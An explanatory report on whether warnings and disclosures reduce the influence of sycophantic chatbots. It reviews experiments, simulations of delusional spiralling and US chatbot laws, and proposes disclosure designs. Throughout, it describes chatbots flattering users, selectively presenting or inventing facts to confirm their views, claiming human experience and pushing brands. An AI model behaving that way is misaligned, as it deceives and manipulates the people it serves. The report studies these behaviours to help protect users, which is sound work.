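False alarms matter because people could follow the chatbot less often by becoming suspicious of everything it suggested. The compliance figures cover only decisions made after manipulative replies, so they don't measure whether people also rejected more good suggestions. Over weeks of ordinary use, frequent false alarms might also teach people to dismiss the dog without reading its message.

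### Sycophancy was the tactic people followed most

Participants could click a flag on any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. Even people who had just read a briefing on the five tactics flagged only about one in ten manipulative replies. The groups also gave similar answers when the researchers asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been.

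The low numbers in the alert groups are hard to interpret, because someone who has just seen a warning about a reply may see no point in flagging it again. Still, the simple alerts changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation afterwards, so a warning may work without making people confident that they can spot manipulation themselves.

Across all five groups, users flagged only 4 percent of the sycophantic replies and followed 77 percent of the suggestions in them, the highest rate for any tactic. They flagged 14 percent of the replies that claimed human experience but still followed 73 percent of the suggestions in them. Users followed suggestions least often when the replies showed brand bias, at 29 percent.

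These figures don't show that flattery was the most persuasive tactic. The experiment didn't test the same suggestions without the compliments, and people may have liked the suggestions themselves. Brand bias also involved a different decision, choosing between two named options rather than accepting or declining a single idea. Since the rates for each tactic combine people with and without alerts, they also don't show whether alerts helped against sycophancy in particular.

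The scripted sycophancy was also simple. The second model checked for "hollow flattery about the user", such as praise for being insightful. The comment "anyone would have felt hurt", about the quarrel with the sister, contains no such praise and might not trigger an alert. To recognise it as sycophancy, the program would need some way to judge whether the user was in the right.

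## Why warnings lower trust more than they change decisions

A user who has read the banner faces much the same problem as the alert program. The user knows that approval can be meaningless, but must still decide how much weight to give this particular approval. A calculation with invented numbers shows how a perfectly logical user would decide, and why even that user could trust a chatbot far less and still be almost as sure of being right.

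### What one approval should be worth

Suppose the user plans to wait until the sister apologises and thinks the plan is as likely to be good as bad. An honest advisor approves 80 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

odds after approval = odds before × (share of good plans approved ÷ share of bad plans approved).

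The odds start at 1 to 1. The honest advisor's approval multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, giving odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent confidence.

Now take a chatbot that approves any plan 80 percent of the time and judges honestly the rest of the time. Its approval rates are:

- good plans: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.96
- bad plans: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84

Its approval multiplies the odds by 0.96 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.14, which should move the user from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

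To get this right, the user has to know how often the chatbot approves automatically. A user who estimates 30 percent when the true rate is 80 percent will calculate approval rates of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86 and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44. The odds rise by a factor of 0.86/0.44 ≈ 1.95, and confidence rises to 66 percent. If the user asks about the plan in five different ways and treats the approvals as independent, the odds reach (0.86/0.44)⁵ ≈ 28.5, or 97 percent confidence.

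| Automatic approval, as the user imagines it | Confidence after one approval | After five |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 99.9% |
| 30% of the time | 66% | 97% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 88% |
| 80% of the time | 53% | 66% |

A label that says the model "may agree" is consistent with every row except the top one. Someone who reads it and moves from "never" to "30 percent" trusts the chatbot much less as an advisor, but five approvals still leave them 97 percent sure, down from 99.9. This can happen even if their only mistakes are guessing the rate wrong and assuming the approvals are independent.

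That assumption matters a lot because a chatbot that has taken the user's side once will probably take it again, so later approvals add little evidence. If they only repeat the first approval, the user who guessed 30 percent should stay at 66 percent no matter how many times they ask.

Real users don't seem to add up approvals this mechanically. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, after eight rounds of endorsement, people rated themselves only about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right. The calculation still shows that a vague label can fail even for an ideal reasoner.

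### Simulated users who knew about the sycophancy

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, followed this kind of reasoning through long conversations. They wanted to explain cases in which people became certain of outlandish ideas after weeks with a chatbot. Each of their simulated users starts undecided about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe, and goes through up to 100 rounds:

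1. The user states an opinion. The more confident they are in a view, the more likely they are to state it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. When it is impartial, it picks at random. When it is sycophantic, it picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

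The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted how often users became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. Users who assumed the chatbot was impartial almost never reached that level of certainty when it really was impartial. When every reply was sycophantic, half of them did, because each user grew more certain of whatever they had said at the start. Even when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic, the rate rose significantly.

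Other simulated users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and only had to work out how often it was being sycophantic. This knowledge greatly reduced the number of spirals at every level of sycophancy. But when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At 60 percent and above, the rate fell because such constant agreement is easy to detect. So in this model, a company that reduced sycophancy from 90 to 50 percent could make spirals more common among users who are on their guard.

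Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts also helped, but not completely, because it could still choose the true facts that suited the user. Informed users fared worse with this chatbot than with the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect statistically.

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal users as an upper limit on how well real people could resist sycophancy. That limit holds only if the chatbot is the user's sole source of information, as it is in their model. Real users can also ask a friend or relative. But the model's informed users had far more information than a warning banner provides, and up to 100 rounds to learn. Two of the best-known real cases suggest that suspicion may not be enough. Eugene Torres, who came to believe he lived in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, both began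 to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) added a second person to the simulation, who talks to the user afterwards and takes them at their word. At a high rate of sycophancy, knowing about it cut users' own rate of delusion from about 45 percent to almost none. Yet these informed users still distorted the listener's beliefs 85 to 95 percent as much as naive users did. Konigsberg attributes this to moderate opinions raising no suspicion. Part of the effect may also come from how distortion is measured. The baseline is a user who talked to an impartial chatbot and mostly learned the truth, so a user who learned nothing and passes that on also counts as a source of distortion.

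### True examples that lead nowhere

Selective truths also mislead real people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) first proved that evidence chosen to fit a user's hypothesis makes the user more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

A small example shows why. Many users consider two explanations, A and B, equally likely. Half of them tell the chatbot "A" and half "B", and the chatbot's evidence fits the stated explanation 60 percent of the time. After one round, half of all users are 60 percent confident in A and the other half are 60 percent confident in B. Average confidence in A is still 50 percent, whichever explanation is true. With an impartial source, and A true, the average would be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 percent and would keep rising. In general form, the result is

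average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀),

where h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew before, and d₁ is the chatbot's new evidence. Individual users drift toward certainty, but as a group they learn nothing.

Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play a guessing game with GPT-5.1. The chatbot showed them the numbers 2-4-6 and asked what rule the sequence followed. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence. Every sequence was supposed to fit the true rule, but the chatbot's method of choosing sequences varied.

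| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. Someone who thought the numbers increased by 2 might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule, whereas 2-8-14 would have shown that the guess was wrong. The advantage of random sequences may be somewhat overstated, because 16 percent of the people shown them never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

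Batista and Griffiths didn't test a warning, but one might have done little, because a participant who had read "this chatbot may agree with you" would still have found no false statement to reject. They needed a sequence the chatbot hadn't shown them. Likewise, a user who distrusts a sycophantic reply about the quarrel still doesn't learn the sister's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that such replies tended to leave out the other person's point of view.

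### Could "halved" and "no reliable effect" mean the same thing?

Orchinik and Rand concluded that a warning roughly halved AI persuasion, while Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable effect on what people decided about their conflicts. We should put both results on one scale before looking for a psychological explanation.

The banners lowered self-perceived rightness by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations. Orchinik and Rand reported results in points out of 100, so converting them to standard deviations requires a figure for how much people's answers vary. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 20 to 30 points for the housing scale, which averages five answers, and 25 to 35 points for single political questions. For choices between options, it uses the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, which is about 49 percentage points in the bookshop and 48 in the alert experiment.

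| Warning | What it reduced | Reduction in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy or impact banner | Self-perceived rightness | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| General warning (housing) | Shift toward the model's side | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| General warning (15 topics) | Shift toward the model's side | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| "Sponsored" label and briefing | Choosing a sponsored book | 0.12 |
| Chatbot's purpose and instructions | Shift toward the chatbot's side | 0.19 to 0.27 |
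| Simple alerts during the chat | Following manipulative suggestions | 0.37 |

On these assumptions, the warning that "halved" persuasion and the banner with "no reliable effect" produced changes of about the same size.

The effects can also be converted using the confidence intervals, which imply that answers varied by only about 12 points in the housing experiment and 24 in the other, after adjusting for participants' earlier views. Dividing by those figures gives effects of about 0.15 and 0.14. But participants in the banner experiment were asked about rightness only after the chat, so its figures use the full spread of answers, and the table is the fairer comparison.

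Asking people before and after also made Orchinik and Rand's experiment more sensitive. Its standard error on the housing scale was 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, compared with about 0.055 for each banner. The banner experiment would have needed roughly four to nine times as many participants to match that precision.

Percentages make the gap look even larger because the two effects are measured against different totals. Without a warning, Orchinik and Rand's participants moved 8.42 points, or about 0.28 standard deviations, assuming a standard deviation of 30 points. In the earlier live-chat experiment, the sycophantic and disapproving chatbots left people about 0.6 standard deviations apart on rightness. A reduction of 0.08 standard deviations is 29 percent of 0.28 but 13 percent of 0.6.

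So the two headlines may well describe similar absolute changes, but this isn't certain. The sycophancy banner's interval runs from a slight increase in rightness to a reduction of 0.19, and a tenth of a standard deviation may matter more for an apology than for an opinion on housing. Similar absolute changes also wouldn't explain every difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller disclosure, which quoted the chatbot's instructions, worked better than any banner. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' alerts probably did too, though their experiment had only 30 people per group.

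### Trust has only a loose connection with decisions

If people's decisions depend only weakly on how much they trust a chatbot, a small drop in trust will produce an even smaller change in decisions. That would explain part of the gap between the two effects without any special mechanism.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more also followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions more often, but the correlation was only 0.22. The sycophancy banner lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations. If the correlation reflected the effect of trust on decisions, the banner would change decisions by 0.22 × 0.18 ≈ 0.04 standard deviations, which an experiment of that size would nearly always miss. This estimate is crude because the correlation is with general trust in AI, measured after the task, and may not be causal.

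Perceived objectivity may matter more than other kinds of trust. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a sycophantic reply had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective. A warning that made the model seem less objective might therefore help, but the banners lowered perceived objectivity by only 0.11.

Being good at spotting misinformation doesn't seem to protect people much either. Participants in the alert experiment who did better on a misinformation test flagged more manipulative replies, but they followed the suggestions about as often as everyone else.

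### Whose side the chatbot takes, and what the conversation is about

Warnings worked most clearly with chatbots that argued against what people believed, so people only had to defend their own view. To act on a warning about sycophancy, people have to prepare arguments against their own view, which is less natural.

Ibrahim and colleagues emphasise that sycophancy may be harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns how users see themselves rather than the outside world. They cite 2010 research by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. Conlon and Schwardmann's caveat about identity is consistent with this.

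These explanations are hard to separate because the banner experiment combined a flattering chatbot with a personal subject. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied a chatbot that agreed with people about something impersonal. In the experiment, 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their value in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. Everyone then watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Some also learned how to counter it, for instance by keeping their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism, while the rest learned general prompting skills.

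After the specific training, GPT-4o was much less likely to put a participant's wrong items in exactly the same positions (odds ratio 0.26, 95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it repeated about as many of the wrong items overall, and the final rankings were no more accurate. The experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate improvement. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so it tested the extra training rather than the warning.

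| | Chatbot agrees with the user | Chatbot argues against the user |
|---|---|---|
| **About the user's own conduct** | Banner experiment: no clear reduction in influence | No experiment with a warning |
| **About an outside issue** | Marvel and Ju: overconfidence no lower. Koyuturk and colleagues: final rankings no better | Orchinik and Rand, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: less persuasion |

The bottom row suggests that whether the chatbot takes the user's side matters more than the subject. Marvel and Ju's participants discussed politics, as Orchinik and Rand's did, but with a chatbot that agreed with them. The two experiments measured different things, however, so the comparison isn't clean.

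Two other cases show that agreement can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, the writing assistant favoured a fixed side whatever the user thought, and warnings still failed. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, shoppers had no opinion of most of the books, so the chatbot had little to agree with, and the label still changed little.

Nobody seems to have tested either explanation directly. A direct test would give everyone the same warning and randomly assign them a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with them, on both personal and impersonal subjects. The table's empty cell, where the chatbot disagrees with people on a personal subject, would be especially informative. If a warning helped people resist a chatbot that wrongly blamed them for a quarrel, the personal subject would be unlikely to be the reason warnings fail.

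### Feeling understood

A warning banner addresses what users think of the chatbot, but sycophancy may influence users through how it makes them feel. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this because neither of their sycophancy warnings significantly changed how understood and cared for people felt.

The best evidence that feeling understood matters comes from a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim, Hafner and their co-authors. People who used a sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. In the statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59 percent of the difference in this inclination between them and people who used a neutral chatbot, but greater certainty didn't account for it. The feeling grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

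This is a more convincing explanation of why people come back than of why they think they are right. The 59 percent refers to where people would go for advice, and the same analysis attributed 48 percent to how helpful the conversations seemed and 34 percent to good mood. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the three feelings overlap and the analysis can't isolate any one of them.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the influence of sycophancy doesn't depend mainly on emotional warmth. Cheng and colleagues gave 804 people a reply to an imagined dilemma in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Sycophantic content made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and the style made no significant difference. But reading one reply about someone else's dilemma may not make anyone feel understood, whatever its tone. No experiment has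 yet changed how understood users feel and then tested whether a warning works better.

### "Other people might fall for it"

People often accept that the media influence others but doubt that they are affected themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. A user might read the banner, agree that chatbots flatter people, and still conclude that the advice about the sister was sound. Ibrahim and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why a general warning fails.

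Most users of the biased writing assistant didn't notice its influence on them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general notice that AI may be biased had no detectable effect, but a more personal notice, that ChatGPT favoured the party the participant opposed, reduced persuasion.

Orchinik and Rand's general warning doesn't fit this explanation easily, because it worked even though it described language models in general and didn't suggest that the reader was especially vulnerable. The explanation remains untested, since none of these researchers reported asking warned participants how easily the chatbot could influence them compared with other people, a question that would be easy to add to a survey.

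### Timing

Timing is the only one of these explanations that researchers have tested directly, and no moment clearly worked best. Warnings failed whether they came before or after the writing task. Alerts during a chat did not clearly do better than a briefing beforehand, and the alerts were also more specific than the briefing, which could explain any advantage they had.

Comparing experiments doesn't support the case for timing. The banner stayed visible throughout the chat and had no clear effect on decisions, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning came before the chat and worked. Interruptions may even be harmful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to disregard a security message in the middle of a task than at a quieter moment.

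### Which problems with human disclosure also occur with AI

The research on human advisors found several ways disclosure can go wrong and one important way it can help. Only some of these have appeared with AI.

| Effect in human studies | Evidence with AI |
|---|---|
| People trust the advisor less | Yes. Banners lowered trust slightly |
| People discount biased advice too little | Probably. Influence often persisted after a warning, but nobody has isolated anchoring as the cause |
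| A warning weakens good advice | Yes, in one experiment on economic misconceptions |
| The advisor exaggerates to compensate | Not in the bookshop, where the models already had orders to push hard |
| The advisor feels licensed to be biased | No direct test on models or companies |
| Disclosure adds pressure to comply (the burden of disclosure) | Not with a bank's chatbot. No measurements of discomfort |
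| Disclosure makes the advisor seem more expert | Not with banners, which lowered trust in the chatbot's competence |
| The advisor gives up the conflict | No direct test on AI companies |

Most of the untested questions are about how the advisor responds to disclosure. In the coin-jar, house-price and dot-guessing experiments, that response largely determined whether disclosure did harm or good. In most of the AI experiments, researchers fixed the chatbot's instructions in advance and measured only how users responded, so the results can't be used to predict how a company would change its model if a law required the banner.

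## Which disclosure designs the evidence favours

A California law requires some chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and a New York law bans sycophancy toward minors. Of all US state laws, these come closest to regulating chatbot flattery, but neither requires a banner about it. In a December 2025 letter to 13 AI companies, 42 attorneys general did demand on-screen warnings about harmful answers.

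### What the rules require in late 2026

| Measure | Status | On chatbots posing as human | On sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled | Nothing |
| New York's S9051B | In force from January 2027 | Bans it with minors | Bans it with minors |
| Attorneys general's letter | A request, not a law | Criticises it | Asks for warnings, notices to affected users and published tests |
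| New York's accuracy notice | Vetoed in November 2026 | Nothing | Nothing specific, only a notice that output "may be inaccurate" |

SB 243, the *Companion chatbots* bill that the California Legislature passed in 2025, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must show a notice at least every three hours that reminds them to take a break and tells them the chatbot isn't human. These notices could help someone who believes a companion is a person. The attorneys general quote a chatbot that wrote, "I'm REAL, and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU". But the user who quarrelled with a sister already knows the advice comes from a machine. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, telling people that a chatbot was AI made no meaningful difference.

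New York's S. 9051-B (2026) regulates what chatbots write. For users under 18, it bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy", along with 11 other features, such as claims to have human emotions. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000. The law seems to cover most general-purpose chatbots, since it exempts only tools limited to purposes such as customer service. It also seems to protect adults until the company has checked their age.

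A ban can protect a teenager who would ignore any label, but New York's law doesn't define sycophancy. The bill's first version, from January 2026, banned only outputs that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety, and legislators later dropped that condition. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". All eight models in *FIGS* failed in at least a quarter of the test conversations. The scenarios were unusually hard, but the results suggest that no leading chatbot could comply with a literal reading of the law.

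The attorneys general asked companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. These include showing permanent warnings about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs" on the screen where users type, telling users directly if they have received harmful sycophantic answers, and publishing safety tests, including tests for sycophancy, before releasing a model. Their letter has no legal force, but they argue that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks.

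Many of these requests resemble a list Georgetown Law (2025) published five weeks earlier. Georgetown Law also wanted the direct notices to include specific examples, which the letter doesn't mention. An example would help because it tells users which advice to reconsider. But the notice would arrive after the conversation, so it could only improve decisions that users can still change.

According to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026), Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill in November 2026 that would have required every generative AI system to display a simple warning about inaccurate output. Hochul objected to the bill's "one-size-fits-all approach", which would have covered artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, and thought it might violate free-speech protections. A sycophancy banner on every chatbot could face the same objections.

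### Ranking the design features

There is no strong evidence that any feature in this table protects people from sycophancy. The ranking gives more weight to experiments that used AI and measured decisions. The sample wordings are invented and untested.

| Rank and feature | Main supporting evidence | Sample wording or screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert on the specific reply | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | "This reply doesn't mention how your sister might see it." |
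| 2. Direction of the bias | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, DiGiuseppe and Robison | "This chatbot tends to side with whoever is typing." |
| 3. Score published for comparison | Sah and Loewenstein | "Sycophantic in 64 of 100 test conversations. Eight leading models ranged from 26 to 64." |
| 4. Source other than the advisor | Sah and colleagues | "An independent testing body wrote this notice." |
| 5. Pause before acting | Sah and colleagues | Two buttons under a draft message to the sister: "Send now" and "Decide tomorrow" |
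| 6. Rate of the bias | None. Robertson found no improvement | "In tests, it approved 96 of 100 good plans and 84 of 100 bad ones." |

Alerts rank first because they significantly reduced how often people followed manipulative suggestions, including sycophantic ones, though in a very small experiment. The sample alert points out that the reply doesn't consider the sister's view. A program can check for this without judging who was right, so this kind of alert may be easier to build than one that flags undeserved approval. But a chatbot could avoid triggering it with a token sentence such as "your sister may see it differently".

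The evidence on naming the direction of a bias comes from larger experiments, but the chatbots in them argued against what many people believed, so the findings may not apply to flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner that named the direction of the bias, and the results were inconclusive.

Publishing a model's bias score works by giving the developer a reason to reduce the bias. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, advisors often gave up a conflict of interest if they would have had to disclose it, but nobody has shown that AI companies respond in the same way. A law requiring scores would also have to specify the test, or companies could choose one that makes their models look less biased.

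In the die-roll experiments, disclosure from an outside source and a pause before deciding eased the pressure people felt from the advisor, but a chatbot probably exerts much less pressure. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest giving patients time at home before decisions such as joining a clinical trial. A pause could be similarly useful when the chatbot itself can send the message to the sister. However, a user who spends the pause asking the same chatbot for reassurance may only become more certain.

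The rate of the bias comes last because people in Robertson's experiment did no better on average when they knew how much advisors typically exaggerated. The sample wording gives two figures because neither is enough alone, but few users would work out from them how little the chatbot's approval means. "Its approval tells you almost nothing" might work better because users wouldn't have to do the calculation.

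### Why a second opinion helps

The evidence for unbiased second opinions is stronger than for most of these features, but it comes only from experiments with human advisors. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested them in the fourth study of their 2011 paper. As Loewenstein and colleagues describe it, people who received a single piece of conflicted advice took it almost at face value, with or without disclosure. Those who heard from two advisors, only one of whom had a conflict, gave the conflicted advice less weight.

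A closer analysis found that disclosure seemed to work only when four conditions came together:

1. People knew that the unbiased advice was unbiased.
2. They knew that the other advice came from someone with a conflict of interest.
3. The conflicted advice was clearly biased.
4. They received both pieces of advice at the same time.

The used car example shows why each condition might matter. A buyer who hears $9,000 from the mechanic and $8,000 from an independent garage no longer has to guess how much to subtract. Without the two labels, the buyer might split the difference and pay $8,500. If the mechanic had said $8,200, the disagreement might have looked like an ordinary difference of opinion. And if the buyer had heard the $9,000 a day earlier, they could already have anchored on it. These explanations are plausible, but the conditions came from a closer look at the results, so they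 need a separate test.

Robertson also found that disclosure improved people's decisions when an unbiased advisor was available. Access to unbiased advice made more difference than anything else in the experiments. But people were poor judges of when they needed it, so Robertson doubts that a market would supply enough of it and suggests mandatory or subsidised second opinions.

This is a reason for chatbots to show a second answer by default. Users who feel sure they are right may not press a button marked "Get another view".

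### A second answer beside the first

Here is how a company could build this for the quarrel with the sister:

1. A program rewrites the user's account as a neutral description of a dispute between siblings A and B, leaving out the user's opinion of who was right.
2. The chatbot answers the user's original message as usual.
3. A separate model, preferably from another developer, receives only the neutral description and an instruction to make the best reasonable case for B. It has no information that A is the user, and it doesn't receive the first answer.
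4. The screen shows both answers at the same moment and at about the same length.

| The chatbot's answer | The case for your sister |
|---|---|
| *This chatbot tends to side with whoever is typing.* | *A separate model wrote this. Its task was to argue your sister's side.* |
| Your reaction was understandable. Anyone would have felt hurt. | She may have felt criticised in front of the family. Your leaving without a word could have hurt her too. |

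This design meets two of the four conditions, since it discloses the chatbot's bias and shows both answers together. The contrast might also make the first answer's bias easier to see. But the second answer is also biased. It would argue the sister's side even if she had behaved terribly, so the fact that it takes her side is no evidence that the user was wrong. It is useful because it raises considerations that the first answer left out.

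The second answer would be more impartial if the separate model judged the dispute between A and B instead of arguing for B. In the earlier calculation, the user's confidence in waiting for an apology rose from 50 to 53 percent after the chatbot approved. If the second model judged as well as the honest advisor in that example, its disapproval would then lower that confidence to 22 percent, and its approval would raise it to 82 percent.

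Those figures are optimistic. Two models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, and both depend on the user's account of the quarrel. If the user never mentions having insulted the sister, neither model can take it into account.

The impartial judgement seems better when the user wants to know who was right, and for factual questions, where a compulsory opposing answer would make users doubt things that are true. The opposing case may be more useful when the user is deciding what to say to a sister. The system should omit it when someone describes abuse, because it could put them in danger. Both versions cost more to run than a single answer, and some users will read only the answer they like. Nobody seems to have tested either version with sycophantic advice.

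### Telling people that the law requires the notice

Some people treat a disclosure as a sign of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, tested whether telling people that the law requires the disclosure prevents this. Participants read an email in which an insurance agent recommended one of two identical car insurance policies from different companies, supposedly because the company offering it had better customer service. Some versions disclosed that the agent earned a higher commission on that policy, and some of these added that the law required the disclosure.

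Participants discounted the recommendation more when the email disclosed the commission, and more still when it said the law required the disclosure. Mentioning the requirement seems to have had this effect partly by making the agent look less trustworthy. That makes sense, because an agent who has to reveal a commission deserves no credit for being open about it.

Because the policies were identical, participants lost nothing by distrusting the agent. If the recommended policy had been better, the same disclosure could have pushed them toward a worse one. They also only said which policy they would be more likely to buy, and never had to refuse the agent in person. In Sah and colleagues' experiment with a recorded doctor, knowing that the law required a disclosure didn't make people less worried about causing offence.

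A chatbot's bias notice could end with the sentence "State law requires this notice." Adding that sentence to a banner would probably help little, since the tested banners lowered trust and so don't seem to have made the chatbot look especially honest. The sentence might help more when the chatbot admits its own bias in a reply, because users could otherwise mistake the admission for candour.

### Disclosure compared with changing the model

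All these designs ask users to correct for sycophantic answers, but a company can also make the answers less sycophantic. *Ask don't tell*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, found that models are less sycophantic when users ask a question than when they state an opinion.

The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into statements with the same content. They varied how certain the user sounded and whether the text began with something like "I believe" or "the user believes". Two other models graded the responses of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

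According to a summary of AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, questions produced almost no sycophancy, while versions not phrased as questions scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy was also higher when the user sounded more certain or wrote in the first person. So "I'm convinced I was right to leave the dinner" should draw more agreement than "Was it right to leave the dinner?"

The researchers tested two remedies based on this. In one, the model rephrased the user's message as a question before answering. In the other, a separate model did the rephrasing and passed on only the question. Both reduced sycophancy much more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and using a separate model worked best.

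These results come from single replies to artificial messages. In *FIGS*, nearly all failures occurred after the user pushed back, so rephrasing only the opening message might not help much. The comparison with direct instructions may also depend on the model and the wording. AISI tested older models, and in *FIGS* an instruction to put accuracy first worked well on GPT-6 Astra.

Neither study measured what the better answers did for users, so we can't compare rephrasing directly with a banner. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that a model's supportiveness affects decisions, but Ibrahim, Hafner and their co-authors' comparison with a neutral chatbot suggests that changing the model may also have a limited effect on some decisions.

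Still, it has a clear advantage over a warning because the user gets better information without having to notice a banner, estimate a bias or imagine the sister's point of view unaided. The main obstacle is commercial, since many users prefer the sycophantic version.

A notice could also help users change the answers they get, by advising them to "ask whether you were right instead of saying that you were" rather than only warning that the model "may agree with you". But such advice may not be enough, since training people in similar techniques didn't make their final rankings more accurate in Koyuturk and colleagues' study.

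### What labels can still contribute

Better decisions are not the only reason to use a label. Loewenstein and colleagues found many ways for disclosure to fail, but still consider it inherently desirable because people deserve accurate information when they make a choice. A user who reads the banner and keeps asking a flattering chatbot for advice was at least free to decide otherwise.

A banner also needs no retraining or extra computing, and in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, any harm it did to users' decisions was probably small. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning can also weaken the effect of good advice. This drawback is greater for a chatbot that seldom flatters anyone, so the case for a label is strongest for the most sycophantic models.

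People who saw the sycophancy banner also said they were slightly less likely to return to the chatbot. If they did return less often, sycophancy would cost companies some business. But if every chatbot carried the banner, no company would have a reason to make its model less sycophantic. A law could create one by letting a company remove the banner once its model did well enough on an independent test.

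Labels may help outsiders as well. A company that tells users its chatbot flatters them can hardly advertise it as an objective adviser. According to ABC News, eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that it had deceived adults. A company's statements to users could matter in such cases, but they could help either side, because the company might cite a label as evidence that it had warned people. A label that gives a specific figure would be easier to check against independent tests than one that says "may".

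### Could labels displace stronger remedies?

The most serious objection to labels is that they let legislators and companies show they have acted, which may reduce the pressure to do something more effective. Loewenstein and colleagues also warn that disclosure must not replace harder work, such as eliminating conflicts of interest.

Recent events in the United States don't fit this pattern well. California began with the notices in SB 243, and less than a year later it required chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the ban on sycophancy toward minors and about three weeks later vetoed the accuracy notice. The attorneys general listed on-screen warnings alongside audits, recalls and separating revenue decisions from safety decisions.

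Companies don't seem to treat every label as a convenient substitute either. Campbell reports that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others lobbied against the accuracy notice, even though ChatGPT already displays one.

These few cases can't rule out displacement, because nobody can observe the bills that legislators might have introduced if a label hadn't satisfied them. New York's sequence also left most adults with neither measure, because the ban won't cover them once a company has verified their age, and the notice that would have applied to everyone failed.

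A law requiring a sycophancy label needs a clause stating that the label doesn't relieve a company of its duties under other laws. This can reduce the risk that a company answers a complaint about its model by pointing to the label. California's SB 243 includes such a clause for the duties it creates. If legislators have time for only one measure, the evidence favours independent tests with published results over a general warning. Users would still learn about the bias, and developers could have a reason to change the model's answers.

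## How to test a warning in a chat product

Everyone in the banner experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't calculate what share of its influence the warning removed. To find out, researchers need four groups. They would randomly assign people to discuss a conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a neutral model, and show a warning to a random half of the people using each model.

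### The share of influence removed

Suppose the four groups give these average ratings, out of 7, for how far they were in the right. All the numbers are invented.

| | Sycophantic model | Neutral model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Warning | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

The difference is the influence of sycophancy. The share of it that the warning removes is

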